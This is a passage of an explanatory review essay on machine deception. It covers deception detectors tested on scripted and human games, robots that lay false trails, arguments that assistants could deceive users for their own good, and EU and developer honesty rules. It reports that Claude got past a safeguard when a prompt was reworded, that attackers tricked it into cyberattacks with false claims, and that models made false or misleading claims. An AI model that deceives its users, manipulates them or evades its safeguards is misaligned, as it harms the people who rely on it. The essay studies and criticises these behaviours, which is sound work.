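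It correctly named both traitors, and nobody else, in 18 of the 25 test games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also got 18, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 16, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 12. (Claude at first refused to continue 16 of the games, apparently because requests for a "reasoning trace" set off a safeguard against extracting its reasoning. It answered when the researchers asked for a "report" instead.)

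The test favoured the small model, which did notably well for its size. Unlike the larger models, it had trained on 225 games from the same generator. It also came from the training run that scored best of eight on these same 25 games, and its two-game lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be chance.

### How far scripted lies stand in for real ones

The researchers also tried the detectors on 20 recorded games between people. The table includes a measure called F1, which combines precision (*P*), the share of accused players who really are traitors, with recall (*R*), the share of traitors that the detector accuses:

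F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

| Detector | Both traitors named, 25 scripted games | Both traitors named, 20 human games | F1 over all rounds, human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B, asked for notes | 6 | 8 | 0.46 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B, asked for notes and tactics | 12 | 4 | 0.43 |
| Best trained detector | 18 | 7 | 0.58 |
| Accusing everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |

Saad and colleagues emphasise that every trained detector had a higher F1 on the human games than the untrained model. However, the best detector barely beat accusing all five suspects in every round (the last row). Two of the five were traitors, so accusing everyone gives a precision of 0.4, a recall of 1 and, by the formula, an F1 of 0.57.

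The best detector did better than chance, since 53% of the players it accused were traitors, compared with 40% for random accusations. But the untrained model's accusations were right 49% or 63% of the time, depending on the prompt. Training mainly made the model name more suspects. The best detector's final verdicts at the end of the game were right less often than those of the untrained model with the simpler prompt.

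One reason may be that the scripts make traitors too easy to recognise. Only loyal players may use tactics such as "evidence sharing," and only traitors may use tactics such as "misframing." In 86% of the labelled statements, the tactic alone identifies the speaker's side. A detector can therefore do well by learning how each side talks. Human traitors, however, can also share accurate evidence to win trust.

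The human games also had six players instead of five, and special roles that were absent from the detector's training data, so the scripted dialogue may not be the only cause of the poor results. A fairer comparison would be to train one detector on scripted dialogue and another on human dialogue from games with the same rules, then test both on new human games. Saad and colleagues acknowledge that their dialogue may lack the hesitations, changes of topic and emotional cues of human deception, and suggest replacing it with lines collected from people.

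Outside games, a detector also has to cope with deceivers being rare. Saad and colleagues mention attackers who persuaded Claude to carry out cyberattacks by claiming to work for a legitimate security firm. Most people who say such things to an AI system are presumably telling the truth. On the scripted games, the best detector accused traitors about 80% of the time and loyal players about 24% of the time. If it kept those rates where one speaker in a hundred was a deceiver, only about 3% of its accusations would be correct:

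0.80 × 1 / (0.80 × 1 + 0.24 × 99) ≈ 0.03.

### Noticing that something does not fit

Another approach is to learn what honest behaviour looks like and watch for departures from it. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) describes such a detector for agents that reason too shallowly to model their deceiver. The final version appeared in 2026 under the name ℵ-IPOMDP.

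Their main test is a bargaining game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 10%. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver has first-order theory of mind and considers only simple senders, who either make random offers or start low and raise their offers after a refusal. He refuses low offers from a sender who bargains in order to push them up, but accepts any offer from a random sender because refusing doesn't raise later offers.

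A second-order sender exploits this by posing as random. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a bargaining sender would hardly ever make, and then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver's use of Bayes' rule works against him because a random sender is equally likely to make any of the 11 possible offers. It produces every sequence of 12 offers with the same probability, (1/11)¹², even one with a long run of low offers. The deceiver kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

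The detector adds two checks, which the receiver makes by simulating how each kind of sender would behave:

- **Is the pattern typical?** The receiver compresses the simulated sequences of offers with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, and does the same with the real one. Repetitive offers compress unusually well.
- **Are the earnings typical?** Someone who accepts 12 random offers can expect about 6 units, give or take 1.1. A sender who offers 60% once and 10% eleven times hands over only 1.7.

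When a kind of sender fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. If he rules out every kind he can imagine, he concludes that he is facing someone outside his model of the world and refuses all further offers. Refusing costs both players money, and the deceiver can predict it, so the deceiver has a reason to behave better.

With the detector in place, the deceiver still posed as a random sender, but it had to vary its offers and pay the receiver more to avoid setting off the alarm. In one version of the simulation, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

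A fairer split can still leave the receiver worse off. If the deceiver's earnings fall from 9 to 3 and the receiver's from 3 to 2, the ratio between them halves, but the receiver loses a third of his money. Alon and colleagues found that some settings cut the receiver's earnings by more than half compared with having no detector.

Strict settings also cause false alarms. If the receiver wrongly decides after four offers that a random sender is deceiving him, he gives up the remaining eight, which are worth about 4 units. The threat gains him nothing, because a random sender does not react to it. An unexpectedly generous partner can also cause a false alarm, unless the designer switches off that part of the earnings check. No setting was best against every sender.

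In a second game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the detector protected a bluffer. Without it, a third-order opponent saw through a second-order player's bluff about which payoffs were in force and exploited it. With the detector, the bluffer noticed that the opponent was behaving strangely and switched to the choice with the best worst-case result, after which neither player gained anything.

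These simulations favour the method because the receiver knows exactly how every honest sender behaves. Alon and colleagues suggest that a similar detector could compare a language model's output with what one would expect in context. They did not test this, and it would be much harder because honest people often say surprising things.

### Checking the argument instead of the speaker

Clark and Bringsjord's *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* ends by calling for "logical machines" that would analyse arguments from any speaker, flag invalid steps, warn people and, where possible, repair the reasoning. Clark and Bringsjord also recommend teaching formal logic from elementary school onwards, but they doubt that people could check everything they hear by themselves. They have not presented a working system.

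Such a machine could catch the faulty argument in an example from the same paper. A speaker claims that the state should not execute criminals if milder penalties are enough to deter crime, adds that milder penalties are not enough, and concludes that the state should execute criminals. The conclusion does not follow, because there may be other reasons to reject capital punishment even if milder penalties are not enough to deter crime.

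The machine could also catch the lying machine's illusory inferences. The argument that Cindy doesn't need a mask involves four yes-or-no questions: whether she has recovered from COVID-19, has had the vaccine, poses little threat and needs a mask. A program can try all 16 combinations of answers. In two of them, every premise is true and Cindy still needs a mask, so the argument is invalid. The program could repair the argument by changing "at least one of these statements is true" to "both of these statements are true." The reader would then see that the argument depends on both statements being true, and could ask whether they are.

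A warning alone might not change anyone's mind, since valid rebuttals did little to protect the participants in Clark's second experiment. The program could instead show people one of the two combinations that break the argument.

The larger problem is that much deception involves no invalid step. The lying machine can already argue validly from a false belief that its audience holds, and a logic checker would not flag the argument. If people used a checker, the machine could use more arguments of this kind. To stop it, someone would have to check the premises against the facts.

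Fact-checking a speaker's statements would still not reveal what the speaker left out. It would find nothing to flag when a MindGames persuader wins by choosing which facts to share, or when GPT-4o uses true but misleading statements to argue for a conspiracy theory.

A strict checker would also flag much honest reasoning. Crumbs on Jane's blouse are good evidence that she ate the last cookie, but they don't prove it, because she might have eaten something else. The checker could make the argument valid by adding the missing premise that only the cookie could have left those crumbs. But any argument becomes valid with a suitable extra premise, so the checker needs a way to decide which premises a speaker may leave unstated.

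A checker also has to translate ordinary language into logic, and people dispute even the meaning of "if." Clark and Bringsjord admit that this may have limits. They cite Bringsjord's argument that no computer program can genuinely understand natural language in every case, and note that a system for correcting language models would need to understand what it was correcting. A checker could still be useful for arguments that are easy to formalise, such as the lying machine's.

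A reviewer of Clark and Bringsjord's paper pointed out that the proposal addresses only invalid reasoning, while speakers can also mislead through emotion or their own status. Clark and Bringsjord reply that formal logic can represent emotions. That may help a machine describe an emotional appeal, but it does not make the appeal an invalid inference.

### Where a working deceiver was needed

The logic checker doesn't need a deceiver, because its standard of validity comes from logic and Johnson-Laird had found the illusory inferences before Clark built the lying machine. The experiment with the lying machine did add evidence that people accept such fallacies when someone else presents them, which could help a designer decide which warnings matter most. But a person could have written the same sophisms.

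Language models cheaply supplied the examples of deceptive talk that AVCORP needed, with a label on every line. This was useful in practice because Saad and colleagues had only 20 human games to test on. But they used existing general-purpose models and did not have to build an agent that plans deceptions. They also did not show that scripted lies train a better detector than the same amount of human dialogue would.

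Alon and colleagues could also design their detector without a deceiver, and their method assumes that the receiver has no model of one. Without such a model, they could use simulations of honest senders to limit false alarms but could not similarly tune the detector to catch more deception. They did need a deceiver to find out how well the detector worked. They had to simulate one that knew about the checks to learn that it would adjust its offers to stay just within the limits.

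Of the three cases, this one best supports the defensive justification. It gives a reason to build deceivers for testing, and a simulated sender in a 12-round game was enough for that. AVCORP has not yet had such a test, because its traitors cannot change their lines to get past the detector.

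## Whether such machines should be built and deployed

Testing a detector can justify keeping a deceiver in a laboratory, but it doesn't justify releasing one. Some researchers go further and defend machines that would deceive people in ordinary use. They argue that competition will produce such machines anyway, or that some of the deception would do good.

### Deceiving on the user's behalf

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi made an early version of this case in *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other*, predicting that software agents would deceive on purpose and that their motives would not always be bad. The abstract of the published article, *Artificial liars* (2000), lists war, commerce and fraud among the malicious reasons but also includes deception "for goodwill and in our interest."

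One of Castelfranchi's examples is a database that holds secrets. If it refuses to tell a clerk without clearance what a ship is carrying, the clerk learns that the cargo is sensitive, so a secure system may reply with a cover story such as "medical supplies." Another is an agent that bids in online auctions and should not reveal how much its owner would pay. A third is a personal assistant that misleads its user for the user's good, much as a doctor may play down a drug's side effects to avoid discouraging a patient.

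In the auction example, whether a bidder gains by hiding what she would pay depends on the rules. If the winner pays her own bid, someone who values a painting at €100 should bid less than that. But some auctions charge the winner the second-highest bid. If her only rival bids €80, she pays €80 whether she bids €81 or €100, and a bid of €79 loses her the painting, so she gains nothing by hiding its value to her. "Necessarily" is therefore too strong for this case, and Castelfranchi also asked how designers could remove the incentive to lie. The assistant is more troubling than the bidding agent because it deceives the person who relies on it.

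Will Bridewell, a computer scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, and the philosopher Alistair Isaac defend everyday deception by robots. In a Gizmodo interview about their 2017 book chapter on why robots need to deceive, they point out that people often mislead each other in helpful ways, as when someone feigns interest in a colleague's football team or an engineer triples a time estimate to leave room for problems. They say robots that work closely with people, for example as nurses or guides, would need to do the same to fit in. Isaac adds that a robot able to lie could misdirect a murderer who asks where his victim is, while other robots could only keep quiet.

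Bridewell and Isaac also argue that a machine must understand deception to respond to it sensibly. In *Reasoning About Deceit*, they imagine a used-car salesman who says that the wheels are in great condition. A lie would suggest that the wheels are bad, while paltering (misleading with a true statement) would suggest that something else is wrong with the car, so the buyer should ask a different question in each case. To tell such cases apart, a machine needs theory of mind and a way to represent competing goals. On this account, people normally follow norms such as being truthful and polite, but deceive when an ulterior motive, such as selling the car, outranks them.

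This is a good reason to build robots that understand deception, but a weaker reason to let them practise it. A programmer could give a robot the whole ranking of goals and keep truthfulness at the top. The comparison with polite colleagues is also imperfect, because much of the value of a colleague's false compliment about a haircut comes from the real goodwill it usually shows, and a robot may have no goodwill to show.

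### A robot that left a false trail

According to Georgia Tech, its researchers Alan Wagner and Ronald Arkin studied in 2010 how a robot could hide by deceiving a pursuer. *Acting Deceptively* (Wagner and Arkin, 2016) describes a robot on a military base that attackers are about to overrun. The robot can hide in one of three corridors, and an enemy soldier has time to search only one.

The robot has a "partner model" of the soldier. This contains features for recognising him, the actions he can take and the value to him of each outcome. A Bayesian network predicts where he will expect to find the robot if he notices heat, sounds or tracks. The robot then goes through four steps:

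1. It checks that the soldier's choice affects its own result and that their interests conflict. If so, the situation "warrants" deception.
2. It works out how it would like the choice to look to him. Suppose searching the right corridor is worth +10 to him, searching a wrong one is worth −10, and the robot will hide on the left. It subtracts 20 from the left corridor and adds 20 to the others, so that the left looks like a mistake.
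3. It predicts the effect of each false signal and picks the one that would bring him closest to this view. In one published calculation, heat, sound and tracks that all point to the right corridor make him 93% sure of it.
4. It leaves the signal and hides.

Wagner and Arkin first simulated this with eight types of seeker, one for each combination of infrared, hearing and vision. A false heat signature can't deceive a seeker without infrared. Before hiding, the robot could ask up to three questions about the seeker's sensors, which the seeker answered honestly. The robot escaped 78% of the time when it asked nothing and 95% when it asked all three.

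A seeker who guesses will miss the robot 67% of the time, so even the uninformed robot had gained something from its false signals. The informed robot was close to the best possible score. One type of seeker has no sensors and can only guess. If the robot fooled the other seven types every time, it would escape in

7/8 + (1/8 × 2/3) ≈ 96%

of games. This is clear evidence that knowing the target helps a deceiver, because Wagner and Arkin varied only how much the robot knew. However, it knew about sensors, which is much less than knowing what someone believes.

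They then used two small wheeled robots with cameras. Coloured markers stood along the routes to three hiding places. The hider drove to each place ten times and recorded which markers it knocked over. To deceive the seeker, it set off towards one place, knocked over the usual markers and then went to another. The seeker had learned separately which markers tended to fall on each route. If it found only the red one down, for example, it calculated a 94% probability that the hider had gone to the centre.

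The deception worked in 15 of 20 trials. All five failures happened because the hider did not knock over the right markers. But a seeker guessing at random would miss at least 15 times out of 20 in about 30% of such experiments, so the success rate alone is weak evidence that the false trail misled the seeker. A better test would compare this hider with one that left an honest trail, which the seeker could often have followed correctly. Wagner and Arkin did not run that test. Their seeker also never considered that the trail might be false.

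Some researchers have suggested uses for deceptive robots beyond the battlefield. A rescue robot might deceive a panicking victim to calm him, and a care robot might deceive a traumatised patient to get her to cooperate. Others have considered robot tutors, which might exaggerate a pupil's progress to keep him motivated.

The robot's rule for when to deceive would need an ethical check before anyone used it for these purposes. Under the rule, a situation "warrants" deception when the target's choices matter to the robot and their interests conflict, which is true of many sales. "Warrants" here means only that deception would benefit the robot. The rule doesn't take into account whether the target deserves the truth. Wagner and Arkin encourage people to discuss what regulations should constrain designers before such robots are in use. Arkin told Georgia Tech that "significant ethical concerns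 can arise" when this research leaves the military domain.

### What deception does to people and to shared knowledge

The most direct objection is that a deceiver bypasses the other person's reason. A deceptive seller decides what a buyer will conclude and uses her reasoning to get her there, instead of giving her reasons she can assess, as an honest seller would. The European Commission's guidelines on AI manipulation rely on a similar idea. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, they aim to protect people from becoming "mere tools for achieving certain ends."

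Bridewell replies that nobody forces us to believe what we hear, and that we judge a robot's statement by its source, context and content, as we would a salesperson's. That is a fair answer to anyone who equates deception with force, but people can only weigh what they notice. The lying machine's fallacies persuaded people even when those people had a valid rebuttal in front of them.

Deception can also harm people who were never its targets. If a hospital's robots tell comforting lies and the patients find out, a patient who then hears that her scan is clear has reason to doubt it, even if it is true. When a human nurse lies, patients may distrust only that nurse, but copies of the same program follow the same policy, so one exposed lie is a reason to distrust all of them. Sarkadi argues that AI deception is already reducing trust across society.

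Another objection is that these machines could give more power to the side that already knows more. Castelfranchi observed that companies were developing online commerce mainly to benefit sellers, who already knew more than buyers. He hoped that software agents could help consumers catch up. The gap grows when one side can experiment on everyone else. Suppose a sales program tries two pitches, each on half a million people, and about one in ten buys. The seller can then detect a difference of around 0.2 percentage points in how often the pitches succeed, which is worth 2,000 extra sales per million conversations. Each buyer sees only one conversation and can't tell that it is the product of an experiment.

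A seller can have this advantage without a detailed profile of each buyer. Personal information added very little in the largest study of political persuasion by AI. Knowing what works on people in general may help a seller more, and the lying machine used this kind of knowledge in its theory of common mistakes.

Sarkadi's broadest warning is about a "Tragedy of the Digital Commons." In the original tragedy of the commons, each herder gains by adding another animal to a shared pasture, until overgrazing ruins it for everyone. Sarkadi fears that deceptive agents could similarly pollute the information that people and machines share.

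Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of deception*, model this as a public goods game. If *M* players take part, *C* of them each contribute an amount *c*, and a multiplier *r* represents the benefits of cooperation, every player receives

*r* × *c* × *C*/*M*.

Suppose five people can each contribute one unit of effort to a shared store of knowledge, and the total is multiplied by *r* = 3 and divided equally. If all contribute, each receives 3, a net gain of 2. If one holds back, everyone receives 2.4, which is a net gain of 2.4 for her but only 1.4 for the others. Each person therefore does better by holding back, but if everyone does so, nobody receives anything. A deceiver contributes nothing while appearing to contribute, so the players who punish open free-riders don't punish her.

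In the simulations, cooperation could recover when institutions investigated and punished both free-riding and deception case by case. This supports policing deception but does not show that deceptive machines must be banned. The game may also understate the harm, because its deceivers only take without giving, whereas outside the game a convincing false report can also make people doubt true ones.

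### Who answers for the lie

When Clark and Bringsjord introduced their approach in *Persuasion technology through mechanical sophistry*, they acknowledged that people could use it "for weal or woe." They added that, for now, they were writing "purely as AI engineers, not ethicists."

This remark is defensible, because researchers can explain how something works without settling how people should use it. But the machine's builders had already made an ethical choice when they let it use fallacies. It could detect which of its arguments were invalid, so they could have made it withhold those, and it would still have been persuasive.

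Bridewell takes nearly the opposite view of an engineer's role, and considers ethical training for computer scientists and roboticists the most important safeguard. Clark and Bringsjord later became more worried. In *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents*, they complain that there is little legal, financial or moral accountability for what generative AI does. In the paper that presented Donald, the deceptive car dealer, Sarkadi and colleagues called the implications of deceptive machines that understand other minds ethically "dark".

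Some philosophers doubt that a machine can lie. Castro (2021), in *Lying, computers and self-awareness*, argues that a computer cannot represent its own knowledge that it is lying, and discusses what this implies about whether we can treat AI systems as moral agents. Isaac thinks consciousness matters less than what a system can do. He considers a robot as safe, or as frightening, as a lying person if it can assess right and wrong and check its planned actions.

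On either view, a person or company still has to answer for the harm. Suppose a dealer licenses a language model to sell cars, and the model invents a safety inspection. It might satisfy every definition of a liar, but it has no money to compensate the buyer. The dealer set the goal, kept the profit, and could have checked the model's claims. The developer may have known that its models invent evidence under pressure to persuade, and may have been the only one able to prevent this. Both can be responsible, each to the extent that it could have foreseen and prevented the lie.

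Letting the dealer blame the model would also encourage dishonesty. Song and colleagues cite research in which people behaved more dishonestly when they could delegate to AI, apparently because they passed on the moral responsibility too.

Someone may falsely believe that a social robot cares about her even though nobody meant her to. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) call this deception, but other ethicists, such as Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, reserve the word for false beliefs that someone creates on purpose. Responsibility need not depend on which definition we use, because a company that learns its customers believe the robot cares about them, and keeps selling it without correcting them, can no longer call the belief an accident.

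### A bluff, a comforting lie and a sales pitch

These arguments do not count equally against every kind of deception.

A poker program raises with a weak hand, and its opponent folds. She agreed to a game in which players bluff, and she can bluff too. She can reason fully about the raise because she knows it may be a bluff, and being bluffed does not weaken her trust in ordinary statements. But her consent covers only moves in the game, not a false claim that the program is human or an excuse like Cicero's about a girlfriend.

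A woman with dementia asks a care robot when her husband, who died years ago, will be home. If the robot tells her he is dead, she may grieve as though hearing it for the first time, and ask again an hour later. If it lies and says he is at work, she may relax.

The objection about reason is weaker here, since her illness may prevent her from using or remembering the truth. Many people also seem to accept such lies. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues studied how people judge robots that deceive in medical, cleaning and retail settings. According to Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, the nearly 500 participants looked more favourably on a robot that lied to spare a patient emotional pain than on a cleaning robot that secretly filmed people. But they were judging described scenarios, and people may accept a lie told to someone else that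 they wouldn't want to be told themselves.

The robot could often avoid both the lie and the shock by saying, "You must miss him. What is he like?" If that fails, the lie is easiest to defend when she agreed to such comfort before her illness advanced and when it is told only for her benefit. The same words would be much harder to defend if the care home used them to keep her quiet because it had too few staff.

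People's judgement of a price tends to move towards the first number they hear, which psychologists call anchoring. A program selling a used car could exploit this bias by first saying that the car cost €38,000 new, then offering it for €14,000 when similar cars sell for €12,500. Everything the program says is true, but it has chosen the first number to distort the buyer's judgement.

All the objections apply to this case. She has not agreed to a contest of wits, the program's aim conflicts with hers, and it may have tested the opening on thousands of others. Human salespeople do this too, as defenders usually reply, but that is a reason to object when people do it as well. A program can also do it in every conversation at almost no cost.

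### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reported that websites could no longer use AI to trick users into spending money, but the actual ban is narrower. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, it requires all of the following:

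- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These have the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm.

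A manipulative effect is enough, so nobody has to prove that the company intended to manipulate anyone. The law can therefore be applied without settling most of the dispute over whether machines have intentions. The Commission's guidelines do make an exception for misleading "hallucinations" if the provider has warned users that they can happen.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of age, disability or their social or economic situation. This ban, too, applies only when a system seriously distorts people's behaviour and does significant harm. The guidelines give the example of a mental health chatbot that pushes expensive medical products on people with cognitive disabilities.

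*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* calls on companies that provide AI systems to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse and to exclude banned uses in their terms. Companies that deploy the systems must not bypass those safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are severe, the guidelines recommend reading the bans narrowly.

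Much of the research on deceptive machines falls outside the Act. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Act does not apply to research and development before a system reaches the market, except for real-world testing. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act's general exceptions, such as national security, also apply to the bans. A military version of Wagner and Arkin's robot would probably be exempt.

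The poker bluff is very unlikely to break Article 5, since it is a normal part of a game and rarely does serious harm. The comforting lie probably doesn't break it either. But if the robot used the story about the woman's husband to get her to sign away her savings, the lie could fall under both bans.

The sales agent is a harder case because the guidelines count exploiting cognitive biases as a manipulative technique, but a buyer who overpays by €1,500 may not have suffered "significant" harm. The outcome could differ if she were poor, or if the agent talked her into a loan she could not repay. The guidelines also take into account how many people a practice affects.

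Using only true statements would not necessarily protect the seller of a paltering program. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines' definition of deceptive techniques covers "false or misleading information," which suggests that a statement can be misleading without being false. The guidelines exclude transparent and accurate systems that appeal to emotions, but a paltering program is hardly transparent, even if each sentence is accurate. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

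Consumer law is clearer. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices covers misleading omissions and sales methods whose overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer, even if the facts are correct. A regulator only has to show that the practice was likely to influence a purchase and need not prove significant harm. The AI Act leaves the directive in force, so consumer law is the better tool against the sales agent.

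### Disclosure and developers' own rules

Article 50 of the AI Act deals with a different deception, in which a machine passes for a person. The European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on it in July. If a system talks to people, its provider must design it so that users know by the first interaction that they are dealing with AI. The law firm Gleiss Lutz says this includes chatbots, care robots and robotic pets. Calling the system an "assistant" is not enough, and AI companions may need periodic reminders. Most of the Act's rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations*.

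California's bot law, as enacted in 2018, forbids only using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. An operator can comply by telling people they are dealing with a bot.

These laws would cover a commercial game service whose program posed as a human player, as Cicero did in its anonymous league, and covert bots like those the Zurich researchers used on Reddit. They do little about what a machine says after it has identified itself. A sales agent can announce that it is an AI and then exploit anchoring. For the woman with dementia, a notice at the start of the conversation may be useless because she will forget it, and repeated reminders might upset her.

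Some developers' own rules go further. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for model behavior, state that by default models should not mislead users, either by making false statements or by withholding facts that would materially change users' understanding. Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models also rule out white lies and false impressions created with true statements. Role-play that a user has set up does not count as lying under Anthropic's principles.

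| Example | Article 5 | Disclosure laws | Developers' honesty rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poker program bluffs | very unlikely to apply | cover the program's identity but not the bluff | allow it as part of the game |
| A care robot says a dead husband is at work | unlikely to apply unless serious harm follows | require notice that she may forget | rule it out, at least by default |
| A sales agent misleads with true statements | may apply if the harm is significant | cover the agent's identity but not the pitch | rule it out, at least by default |

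The developers' rules cover paltering more plainly than Article 5 does, but the companies can change them. The rules also forbid comforting lies, which are easier to defend than misleading sales pitches. A care home that wanted its robot to tell such lies would have to find a model with looser rules, or have the robot change the subject instead.

A company also cannot assume that its models will follow its rules. When Costello and colleagues told Claude to argue for conspiracy theories, it readily made false claims to support them.
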